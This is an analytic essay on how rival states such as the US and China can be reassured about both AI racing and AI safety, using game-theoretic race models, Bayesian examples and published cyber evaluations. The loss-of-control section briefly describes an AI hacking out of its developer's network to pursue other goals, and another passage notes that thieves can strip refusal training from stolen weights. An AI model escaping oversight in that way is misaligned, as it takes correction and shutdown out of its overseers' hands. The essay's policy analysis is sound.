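# Reassuring rival states about an AI race and about AI safety at the same time

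## The two fears and how one measure can calm one and feed the other

States that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly the United States and China, have two reasons to worry about each other's programmes. The racing fear is that a rival is pushing for an AI lead that it could use against others. The safety fear is that a rival's AI will cause serious harm that its makers did not intend. Diplomats have long experience in calming fears between states, but AI is awkward because a step that calms one of these fears often feeds the other.

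Suppose a company trains a new model and has specialists spend a month trying to get it to plan a cyberattack on a power grid. The model is good at this. The company publishes the test, the result and the safeguards it has added. Officials in a rival state now know that the company looks hard for dangers and reports bad news, so they have less reason to fear an accident. They also know roughly how strong the company's best model is, and if their own developers have nothing like it, they have more reason to fear the race.

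### Basic terms

Reassurance is action meant to lower another state's estimate of the danger you pose to it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller compares it with two older ways of dissuading an attacker, making the attack fail and making it too harmful to the attacker. Reassurance instead aims to make peace look tolerable to the attacker. Mueller expects it to work slowly, because foreign audiences can nearly always find some word or action that fits their existing suspicions. A state that stops racing should not expect its reputation to improve much.

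A confidence-building measure is a step, often voluntary, that reduces uncertainty between states without itself limiting their arms. The practice spread during the Cold War, and common examples are crisis hotlines, foreign observers at military exercises, and rules for encounters between rival navies' ships. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) collects proposals from a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The proposals include hotlines, incident sharing, system cards (documents in which a developer describes a model, its tests and its risks), watermarks on AI-generated content, joint attempts to make a model misbehave, table-top exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations. Such measures need few negotiators, and companies can carry them out as well as governments. States can also change or drop them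 easily, which makes them easier to start but limits what a rival can infer from any one of them.

A costly signal is an act that gives evidence of a state's intentions because a hostile state would lose more by performing it than a friendly one would. A government loses nothing by privately promising good behaviour, so a hostile one can do so as readily as a friendly one. Signals can involve several kinds of loss, and some deter deceivers much better than others.

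A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially in dangerous fields such as cyberattack or biology. Frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that train the most capable models, use these tests to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. This is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. A developer that announces a model has crossed a threshold therefore also reveals roughly how capable the model is, whether or not it wants to.

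The most extreme racing fear is that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every other state and keep doing so. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI can deliver one. The holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below a disastrous level, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, gives reasons for the same doubt. A state could never rehearse a disarming strike on a nuclear power under real conditions, and the defender has decoys, randomised movements and alternative delivery systems. But a government decides whether to attack based on what it believes, and Mueller stresses that beliefs about AI's military power may do as much damage as the power itself.

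### The particular fears inside each family

A designer who aims at "the racing fear" in general will probably miss, because at least three worries go under that name.

The fear about haste is that a rival in a hurry will skip steps. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, offers evidence that companies are hurrying in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. By September 2025, developers typically reported a few days to a few weeks of outside testing before a release, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held back a finished model for many months. He acknowledges that better safety processes explain part of the change. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each stated in their safety policies that they might relax safeguards if competitors did.

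The fear of dominance is about what a rival would do with a lead. In the worst case, which Patell and Guest call "trampling", a state exploits a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. A government that expected this might start a preventive war, and might even risk nuclear escalation. To expect it, the government must believe that such an advantage is possible, that the rival is on track to get it, and that the rival would want to use it this way. A reassuring step need only weaken one of these beliefs. The published cyber test in the example above strengthens the belief that the rival is on track and has no direct bearing on what the rival would want.

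The third worry is a sudden jump caused by automated AI research, the use of AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, a small lead could compound into a very large one with little warning. Brundage observes that the Cold War powers had years to work out ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to build up military contacts, whereas the strategic situation in AI could change within weeks or months. Mueller adds that outsiders will find the pace of progress hard to monitor precisely. A government might accept that its rival is only slightly ahead and has no plans to attack, and still fear that the rival's lead will grow suddenly in the next year.

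The safety fear covers four risks, including accidents, loss of control and misuse. An accident is a malfunction, such as when a model gives wrong advice in a crisis or disrupts a network it was meant to protect. In a loss of control, which is more drastic, an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Brundage gives the example of a system that hacks its way out of its developer's network to pursue some other goal with less interference. Misuse is when a model does what a malicious user wants. Fearon worries less about misuse by states than by individuals and small groups, reasoning that if everyone on earth could design a deadly pathogen, somebody would.

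Theft here means copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights has the model. Theft worsens the other safety fears because, as Patell and Guest note, a thief can cheaply remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Brundage cites an assessment by RAND, an American research organisation, that frontier companies were years away from reliably keeping out the most sophisticated state attackers. Rival governments have mixed feelings about this weakness, since they may be stealing weights themselves. Brundage still thinks the United States and China would each rather see the other's models well guarded than have them leak to terrorists or smaller states, much as each would prefer the other to keep firm control over its nuclear weapons.

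Foreign governments have a stake in these harms because the harms cross borders. Each harm also calls for different evidence, since months of careful testing for accidents don't show that a model's weights are safe from spies.

### Why a company's test results become evidence about a state

In most arms races, the government that feared an accusation also owned the weapons and could decide what to show. With AI, companies train most of the leading models, run most of the tests and choose what to publish, and outsiders cannot easily check any of it. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, contrasts AI with missiles, which a rival can count. Progress in AI is hidden in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. A rival has to infer it from evidence such as published evaluations, disclosures about models and the scale of a developer's computing power.

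Companies publish these things to satisfy regulators, attract customers or warn the public, not to reassure foreign ministries, and their timetables may have nothing to do with diplomacy. Kreps worries that companies' independence weakens a government's ability to signal, and that a corporate misstep could set off an escalation no government chose.

Foreign states may still take the evidence as a sign of national power, and Patell and Guest give three reasons why. A government can buy advanced AI from companies that stay formally independent, as the US military has begun to do through contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government and the companies may grow closer later. Even where their ties are weak, a rival may believe they are close.

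The People's Liberation Army's reaction to AlphaGo is a good example of the last point. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go in 2016, was a company's research project with no military purpose. In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 dissertation, Xiao studied the reaction through more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. Xiao used the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without an event by building a comparison from cases the event did not affect, and found that AlphaGo's release led to a significant rise in military publications on AI. Xiao calls the release a "Sputnik moment" for China. A close reading of the texts supported this explanation. Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power, and in the passage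 that Patell and Guest quote, Xiao concludes that they treated what private firms could do as an extension of what the state could do.

The finding is limited because it concerns a single event, and people who write for military journals do not decide on war. Mueller also raises the opposite possibility, that Chinese leaders doubt whether Washington could control and use an advanced system built by an American company. Some American analysts also treat Chinese companies as part of the state. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says the Chinese Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector", and treats the products of at least seven Chinese developers as a national security threat.

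The technology makes this reading more likely. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that general-purpose models make civilian and military work unusually hard to tell apart because adapting a model from one to the other takes so few resources. A model trained for medical diagnosis could help sort battlefield casualties, and computing power bought for climate research could run war simulations. Hickey finds this ambiguity at every stage from inputs to deployment, so a rival cannot determine intent by looking at the model. The rival has to guess from the company, the government behind it and the general state of relations.

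The people who produce the evidence are often not the people whose intentions it supposedly reveals. Anyone designing a measure should ask which of them can deliver it. A government's promise that its developers will test carefully is worth little if the government cannot bind them, and a rival may draw conclusions about a government from a company's openness even if the government had no part in it.

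### Brundage on showing that AI is benign

Most proposals address only one of the two kinds of fear. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay written before the US election of November 2024, Brundage tries to address both by asking how to signal benignness credibly. He means demonstrating that an AI system, or the organisation behind it, is not a significant danger to third parties. He chose "benignness" because "safety" usually suggests accidents, and he wanted to include deliberate harm as well.

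Outsiders should have high confidence in four things:

- The developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, enable others to cause one, or guard its work so poorly that a thief could.
- Its statements about risks, and about what it has done to reduce them, are complete and accurate.
- Its statements about how people use the technology, and about the limits on that use, are complete and accurate.
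- It has no current plan to harm others on purpose, and if that changed, visible signs would appear early enough for others to respond.

The first condition covers all the safety fears, at least where the harm would be catastrophic. Only the last condition concerns intent, requiring that there be no hostile plan and that any change come with early warning. The two conditions about honesty address both fears, since a developer that misreports its test results may be hiding negligence or progress.

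Brundage sees two obstacles to proving that an AI developer is benign. AI is a general-purpose technology, so the same system can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. And the evidence may expose the developer's security arrangements, its users' privacy or its intellectual property. Arms control has a similar problem, called the transparency-security tradeoff, because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without endangering the inspected state. One remedy he proposes is attestation, in which a neutral auditor or other trusted party vouches for a claim without releasing the evidence. He also wants governments to track computing power, because proof that one project is benign won't reassure anyone who suspects a second, hidden one.

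Brundage's account is a good checklist, but it does not fully address the fear of losing the race. Its last condition concerns plans, so a state with no hostile intentions could meet it in full and still be far ahead. A rival that fears dominance may care more about what the leading state could do than about what it now intends. The promise of early warning is also weakest for a sudden jump. Brundage excludes one kind of relative loss, being outcompeted economically, and accepts that some militaries may prefer to look threatening in order to deter others.

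He does connect the families. When nobody can show that they are being careful, each developer assumes that others are skimping on safety and does the same to keep up. Developers find it easier to be careful when they know that others are being careful too.

### A test for any proposed measure

A step reassures a rival about racing if a state that is not racing would be more likely to take it than a racing state would. If a racing state would be more likely to take it, the step raises the fear of racing, whatever the state taking it intended. If both are equally likely to take it, the step gives the rival no information about racing. Comparing a careful state with a careless one in the same way shows how the step affects the fear about safety. A good costly signal is therefore a step that a friendly state would often take and a hostile state seldom would.

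Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a number:

P(racing, given the step) = P(step if racing) × P(racing) ÷ [P(step if racing) × P(racing) + P(step if not racing) × P(not racing)]

The figures in this example are invented to show the method. An observing government initially sees a 40% chance that its rival is racing and a 50% chance that it is careless. The rival's leading developer then publishes a full evaluation, as in the opening case, with methods and scores that reveal a very capable model. The observer puts the chance of such a publication at 60% if the rival is racing and 30% if it is not, mainly because a racing state is more likely to have a model that strong. It puts the chance at 30% if the rival is careless and 80% if it is careful, since careful developers test thoroughly.

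After the publication, belief in racing rises from 40% to 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or 0.24 ÷ 0.42, which is about 57%. Racing now seems more likely than not. Belief in carelessness nearly halves, falling to 0.15 ÷ 0.55, or about 27%.

If an attested pass or fail replaces full publication, an auditor whom both sides trust confirms that the model took an agreed test and met the standard, but releases no scores. The observer learns little about the model's ability, so the likelihood of seeing this evidence is similar whether the state is racing (0.45) or not (0.40). The observer also learns somewhat less about care because it cannot inspect the method, so the likelihood is 0.35 if the state is careless and 0.75 if it is careful. Belief in racing ends at about 43% and belief in carelessness at about 32%. Compared with full publication, attestation leaves belief in carelessness about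 five points higher and belief in racing about fourteen points lower.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the observer would do at each level of belief. Patell and Guest point out that reassurance can be incomplete, as long as it keeps a rival from becoming worried enough to choose preventive war. If this observer would take some drastic step once it thought racing was more likely than not, full publication would lead it to take that step, but attestation would not.

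The exercise depends on many assumptions. The likelihoods are relative weights, since only the ratio within each pair affects the answer. They could not all be literal probabilities of one event, because the racing pair implies that the publication had a 42% chance of happening and the carelessness pair implies 55%.

The largest assumption is that the two beliefs are independent, so the observer learns nothing about one from evidence about the other. Brundage's argument about corner-cutting is a reason to reject this assumption. Suppose the observer still starts with a 40% belief that the rival is racing and a 50% belief that it is careless, but thinks that racing states are usually careless. The observer assigns 30% to the rival being both racing and careless, 10% to racing but careful, 20% to careless but not racing, and 40% to neither. (Under independence, these would be 20%, 20%, 30%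 and 30%.) Weighting these possibilities by the same invented likelihoods gives different answers.

| Invented example | Belief in racing | Belief in carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before any step | 40% | 50% |
| Full evaluation, beliefs independent | 57% | 27% |
| Attested pass or fail, beliefs independent | 43% | 32% |
| Full evaluation, beliefs linked | 47% | 33% |
| Attested pass or fail, beliefs linked | 35% | 33% |

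If the observer links racing with carelessness, proof of care also counts as evidence against racing. Attestation then lowers both fears, whereas without the link it slightly raised one. Full publication loses its advantage on safety, because the signs of racing it contains make the observer think the rival is less careful. An observer could also make the opposite link, reasoning that a state with a comfortable lead has time for long tests, and so take good testing as one more sign of the lead. A designer should find out which link the rival's officials make before choosing between the two measures.

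The two fears can affect each other between states as well as within one observer's mind. Patell and Guest note that governments frightened by an American lead might develop AI recklessly to keep pace. A step that raises the racing fear abroad could therefore make the foreign programme less safe, giving the state that took the step a new safety fear.

The exercise also treats the likelihoods as stable, but they can shift once states know how they are being judged. An aggressive state on the way to dominance gains a great deal from looking harmless, so it may copy a reassuring gesture. Once aggressive and restrained states make the gesture equally often, it no longer helps the rival tell them apart. In Patell and Guest's model, a restrained state may also turn aggressive by the time it holds a decisive strategic advantage. Let p be the chance of that change, V the rival's loss if the leader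 exploits its advantage, and c the rival's cost of fighting a preventive war now. The rival holds back only while p is no greater than c ÷ V. If domination would be ten times as bad for the rival as war, again an invented figure, a chance of change above 10% is enough to lead the rival to attack, even if it fully believed the leader's signal when it was sent.

The rival's estimates of these likelihoods are the ones that matter. A designer who instead relies on knowing their own government's good intentions will nearly always conclude that the measure works.

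### Where common measures may push each fear

The same questions apply to steps other than evaluations, and the literature suggests an answer for some of them. Shoker and colleagues are optimistic about sharing safety methods. They hold that safety research is separate from performance research, so states can cooperate on safety and keep performance work to themselves. If they are wrong about some method, sharing it makes the rival's model more capable as well as safer.

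Hardening and concealing AI facilities protects them, but according to Mueller's chapter, a state can be more reassuring if it leaves itself open to punishment, so it cannot maximise both protection and reassurance. The effect of government control of developers is harder to predict. It would make signals clearer, since one authority would speak for the whole programme, and it might bring stricter safeguards, but it would also confirm what suspicious rivals already believe about the relationship between companies and the state.

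The directions in the table are hypotheses. Testing them means finding out how officials in the rival state interpret each step, which may differ between countries and over time.

| Measure | Racing fear | Safety fear |
|---|---|---|
| Published evaluations | May rise, if the results reveal a strong model | May fall for accident and loss of control; may rise for misuse if the details help attackers |
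| Pauses in development | May fall if outsiders can see that work has stopped; may rise if they suspect it continues in secret | May fall, if the developer uses the time to fix a known problem |
| Tighter security | May rise, because secrecy hides progress and protection removes a vulnerability | May fall for theft, and for misuse by thieves |
| Shared safety methods | May fall as a sign of goodwill; may rise if the methods also improve performance | May fall, if the rival adopts them and they work |
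| Government control of developers | May rise, because the programme now looks like a state project | May fall if control brings stricter safeguards; may rise if it ends outside scrutiny |

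## Deciding whether rivals should know how far along each other is

A rival can learn how strong a model is from a published evaluation. The Bayes' rule example counted this as a drawback because it raised the racing fear, but the amount of harm depends on how the rival responds. A government may stop competing if it learns it is far behind, or drop its precautions to get ahead if it learns it is level. Researchers have used a few formal models to study when to expect each response. In all of them, states are tempted to take risks to win, so the fear of losing creates some of the danger of accidents.

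### A race that the highest score always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus a number called enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

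Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. They consider three conditions: no team knows any capability level, even its own; each team knows only its own level (private knowledge); or every team knows every level (public knowledge). Risk is lowest when no team knows any level. They call this an information hazard because the added harm comes from knowing something true. At maximal enmity, private knowledge is at least as safe as public knowledge. At lower enmity, and where capability matters little compared with risk-taking, public knowledge can be safer.

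In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to true that a team doesn't know its own capability, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

### Adding luck

A model in which the highest score always wins exaggerates the value of a small lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the same structure for two states but let luck decide part of the outcome. Their model has these parts:

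- Capability, x, is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It stands for what a state brings to the race, such as its wealth and military budget.
- Safety, s, is the state's choice between 0 and 1. It is also the probability that the technology works without disaster if that state wins.
- Performance is x − s, so each unit of safety costs one unit of performance.
- Enmity, η, is the loss a state suffers when its rival wins safely. It is above 0 and at most 1.
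- Decisiveness, m, measures how much a lead in performance improves the odds of winning.

The probability that state 1 wins follows a logistic curve:

P(1 wins) = e^(m(x₁ − s₁)) ÷ [e^(m(x₁ − s₁)) + e^(m(x₂ − s₂))]

State 1 chooses its safety level to maximise its expected payoff:

s₁ × P(1 wins) + (1 − η) × s₂ × P(2 wins)

When m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, any lead becomes enough to win for certain, and the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

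If neither state knows any capability level, both choose the same safety level, which Proposition 1 of the article gives as µ ÷ (2η[F(µ) − F(0)]), capped at 1. Here F(c) is the probability that a state's capability, adjusted for the difference between the two states' luck, is below c. If each state knows only its own capability, x, Proposition 2 gives its safety level as the integral of F(c)^η up to x, divided by F(x)^η, also capped at 1. If capabilities are public knowledge, there is a single equilibrium but no general formula for it.

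If two states know they are exactly level, the payoff formula implies that both choose a safety level of s = 2 ÷ (mη), up to a maximum of 1. (The article does not state this result.) At an enmity (η) of 0.9, they take every precaution as long as m is below about 2.2. When m is 6, they choose a safety level of 0.37, which means a 63% chance of disaster. When m is 20, the chance is 89%.

The main finding is that letting rivals see each other's progress encourages caution when they are far apart and risk-taking when they are close. A state that sees it is far behind gains little by cutting corners on safety, so both it and the leader can be careful. Two states that see they are level each have a strong reason to sacrifice safety for a small advantage. If each state instead knows only its own progress, a weak one will cut corners because it is unlikely to win otherwise.

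Which weakness matters more depends on how decisive the race is, represented by m. When m is low, luck counts for a lot, so a small advantage isn't worth risking a disaster, and even evenly matched rivals stay careful. As m rises, states that know they are level cut their precautions quickly, while states with only private knowledge do so more slowly. In the article's main example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge becomes riskier than private knowledge when m passes 6. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that revealing capabilities is the better policy unless the race is highly decisive.

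A race is never riskier when neither state knows its own strength than when each knows only its own. Without that knowledge, a state can't tell whether it needs to gamble, and it knows its rival can't tell either. This comparison matters less for policy, because governments and companies will learn something about their own programmes regardless of any treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat total ignorance as a lower bound on what states know.

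### The fully decisive race in numbers

The limiting case, where the slightest lead wins, shows how much the answer can change. The figures below follow by arithmetic from the two propositions and from Corollary 3.1 of Emery-Xu and colleagues, though neither paper publishes them. All of them assume an enmity of 0.9.

| Probability of disaster | Nobody knows | Each knows its own level | Everyone knows |
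|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| µ = 4 | 0% | 7.5% | 21% |

When µ is 1, dropping every precaution improves a state's performance as much as the largest possible lead in capability would. When µ is 4, the largest possible lead improves performance four times as much as dropping every precaution.

If nobody knows how far along either state is, a state that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ µ, and winning is worth ηs more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at a safety level of s = µ ÷ (2η), which is Proposition 1 with luck removed. With µ at 1, the safety level is 0.56 and the risk of disaster is 44%. With µ at 4, the formula exceeds 1, so both states take full precautions.

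With private knowledge and no luck, F(c) is c ÷ µ, and Proposition 2 reduces to s = x ÷ (1 + η), or x ÷ 1.9. The more capable state always wins, and its capability averages two-thirds of µ. With µ at 1, its average safety is 0.667 ÷ 1.9, or 0.35, leaving a 65% risk. With µ at 4, there is danger only when both states' capabilities are below 1.9. That happens in 23% of races, and the average risk in those races is one-third, so the overall risk is 7.5%.

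Under public knowledge, the leader has to consider how much safety the laggard would give up to win. The laggard's payoff is s if it wins with safety s, and 0.1 times the leader's safety if it loses to a careful leader, so it is willing to cut its own safety to a tenth of the leader's. To stay ahead, the leader can choose a safety level no higher than the capability gap divided by 0.9 (Corollary 3.1). Averaged over all possible pairs of states, the risk is η ÷ µ − η² ÷ 3µ². With η at 0.9, that is 63% when µ is 1 and 21% when µ is 4.

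So public knowledge is not riskier than private knowledge just because decisiveness is high. Capabilities must also vary enough, and on these formulas private and public risk are equal when µ is about 1.44. The article's separate condition for when public knowledge becomes riskier, numbered (2), puts that point at 2.84 for the same enmity, which doesn't fit the propositions. A chart in the August 2023 draft by Emery-Xu and colleagues supports the lower figure, since it shows equal private and public risk in the decisive limit when µ is 1.44. The published article repeats the condition unchanged, so a designer should work from the propositions.

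The effect of disclosure also varies widely between pairs of states, which the averages in the table don't show. Suppose µ is 4 and both states have a capability of 3. With private knowledge, each believes it is probably ahead and takes full precautions, so the risk is zero. With public knowledge, they discover the tie and drop all precautions, and a disaster is certain. If their capabilities are instead 1.5 and 0.3, the leader takes less than full precautions with private knowledge, and the risk is 21%. With public knowledge, the leader sees that the gap is wide enough to take full precautions, and the risk is zero. The averages are the right guide for a standing rule that both states adopt before they know where they stand, but the particular gap matters more for a single disclosure.

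### How well the historical cases fit

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the Manhattan Project. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would achieve. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. Spending rose to 0.4% of American GDP by 1944. The government went ahead with the first test despite some remaining worry that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which the physicist Edward Teller had feared and his colleagues had found improbable. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

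The Soviet biological weapons programme was so secret that its scientists worked in closed cities left off most maps. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, both Soviet biologists and Manhattan Project scientists said they favoured performance over safety because a rival might catch up. The Soviet programme also harmed people outside it when anthrax from a laboratory caused a deadly outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk.

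When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, it revealed that it was slightly ahead in a close contest. The United States then gave its own delayed programme priority and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, in contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to do the same. Secrecy can also mislead, as it did in the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, so the United States built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

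These cases make the mechanisms plausible but don't test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to illustrate it and nobody measured decisiveness or enmity in any of them. The missile race also produced larger arsenals, which is a different outcome from careless development. Evidence on AI is mixed. According to the plain-language summary, leading AI laboratories published their capability results while investing heavily in safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues would predict. Brundage's later figures on shrinking test periods weaken that point.

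### What changes when the assumptions fail

The models assume that safety and performance trade off one for one, but in practice the first precautions may slow development only a little and the last ones a great deal. In earlier work described in the August 2023 draft, states facing a trade-off of this shape chose higher safety levels. If AI development works this way, even close rivals will keep the precautions that barely slow them down, and publicity will do less damage than the table suggests. The models also assume that each state knows exactly how risky its choices are. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even parties trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. A government that wrongly thinks its programme is safe won't become more careful when it learns that it has a comfortable lead.

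A second assumption is that a disaster hurts every state equally. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let some states care less about disaster than others, the race becomes more dangerous in all three conditions, partly because a careful state lowers its own safety in response to a careless rival. They suspect that autocracies care less, by analogy with research on wartime casualties, but this is a guess when applied to AI. Anyone designing a disclosure policy therefore can't assume that the rival fears the same outcomes.

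They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state benefits less from its own precautions, and overall risk rises. This version probably suits AI better, since a model doesn't have to be the world's best to cause harm. A laggard's precautions would then still matter after it has clearly lost.

Capability in these models is fixed from the start, so a state that learns it is behind can cut corners but can't catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, lets the laggard catch up. In its model, two states gradually learn more about a technology, and at each stage they choose whether to use it or wait. A state can also deploy a less powerful version that it understands better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard waits unless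 it draws level, so the shared risk rises as the gap closes. If they are very hostile and the laggard is reasonably capable, the risk falls when the laggard draws level. It gambles while it is behind because a risky early attempt is its best chance, but once level it can reach the same performance more safely.

This complicates the rule that a large gap is reassuring. A bitter rival that is behind but still has a chance could be the worst one to tell about a lead. Stafford and colleagues don't compare openness with secrecy, because both states in their model always see each other's level. They do warn that openness could make an incapable laggard capable by teaching it how to improve.

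Some behavioural evidence also suggests that falling behind is dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants found unsafe development attractive when it offered a chance to catch up, and chose it less often when the maximum risk to themselves was high. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game between two companies. In each round, a company either pays a cost to take a safe step and advance by 1, or takes an unsafe step and advances by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, the company in front at the end wins the prize, and only a winner can suffer the setback that unsafe steps make more likely. A reckless player therefore endangers only its own winnings, whereas governments would have to weigh a shared catastrophe. The experiment is best read as a warning that people who see they are losing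 may not give up as readily as the equations imply.

In the models, states also believe what they learn, but real governments may bluff. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to persuade the United States that competing was futile. The Americans responded by building more. An unsupported claim of a large lead may therefore leave the rival in the private-knowledge condition, where it is convinced that it is weak and is ready to gamble. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out voluntary disclosure and spying. If a state can't make its claims believable, publishing them won't bring the benefits of public knowledge.

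The most serious omission may be preventive attack. In the models, a laggard that sees an unbeatable lead is harmless because it can only lose, but a real state might go to war or sabotage the leader's data centres. Proof of a wide gap can push a frightened rival past the point where it prefers preventive war in Patell and Guest's model. So the disclosure that best encourages care in the race could also be the one most likely to provoke an attack, unless the leader can reassure its rival about how it would use the lead.

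### When visible progress lets rivals slow down

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each state sets its safety level once. Real rivals can also use information about each other to respond as the race goes on. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. There is no danger until the more capable company's AI exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, after which the companies risk a disaster that would end both their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

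The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur when capability is ahead of safety. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full development speed. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), companies that are level with each other won't limit their progress to the pace of safety indefinitely, because each gains by racing ahead. Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both stable. Above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable but permanent racing is not.

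Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, until it deploys its new model. A company that secretly speeds up can now build a lead before its rival reacts. If the hazard is low, no pause lasts, however short the delay, and if it is high, restraint can survive any delay. In between, restraint is possible only if progress stays hidden for less than a certain time. Applying their formula to the profit, discounting and safety-speed values from one of their examples, but with a constant hazard instead of their rising one, shows that raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes this limit about seven times as long.

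Evenly matched rivals therefore have a reason to want visibility, whereas in the earlier models they had a reason to avoid it. If each company can see that the other has slowed down, it can slow down too, and the prospect of a renewed race discourages cheating. Visibility doesn't guarantee this result, since mutual racing remains an equilibrium for every delay. The model also assumes that safety knowledge improves whatever the companies do, so neither can win by neglecting it. The warning about close rivals still applies to a race where corner-cutting is the main danger.

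### What to find out first

A designer should begin by estimating how close the race is and how much a small lead is worth. Both estimates need to include what the rival's officials believe, because they will act on those beliefs. The gap is partly visible in released models, but unreleased ones may change the estimate. The value of a lead is harder to observe, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how confident decision-makers sound about the technology. Officials who say the path to powerful AI is clear, or that success will come soon, probably think a small advantage will decide the outcome. Officials would also think this if they believed automated AI research would turn a lead of months into permanent dominance, and that belief would probably raise enmity too.

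If small leads matter little, the case for openness is fairly strong even between close rivals. Openness also corrects mistakes like the one behind the missile race. If small leads matter a great deal and the rivals are close, publishing exact capability levels is risky. The designer might then try to show only that both sides have kept to an agreed pace, which is the information that restraint depends on in Fudenberg and Koh's model. How far the designer can do this without also revealing capability levels depends on what published evaluations reveal in practice.

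If a state disclosed its progress only when the gap was reassuring, a rival that understood this habit would read silence as a sign that the race was close. A disclosure rule therefore works best if both governments accept it before they know which of them it will favour.

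## Choosing what to publish from a safety evaluation

A developer can decide separately whether to publish each part of a safety evaluation, because the parts affect rival states' fears about the race and about safety differently. A typical evaluation reports task scores, the capability threshold the model reached, the test conditions, dates, safeguards and sometimes a measure of how much AI contributes to the developer's own research.

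### What each item reveals

Task scores are the most useful item for a rival that wants to measure progress. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published scores for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and thought too powerful to release to the public without safeguards. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a target system to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete challenges at that level before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that it estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged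 16.

Like the invented power-grid test, these scores show both that the developer is being careful and that its AI is advancing. A higher score means the model could do more damage, so the scores aren't evidence that it is safe.

The test conditions help readers judge whether the test was serious. The institute directed the model to attack, gave it network access and let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. Performance was still improving at that limit. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. A rival that reads these conditions gets a more accurate picture of progress, which may be more or less alarming than the score alone.

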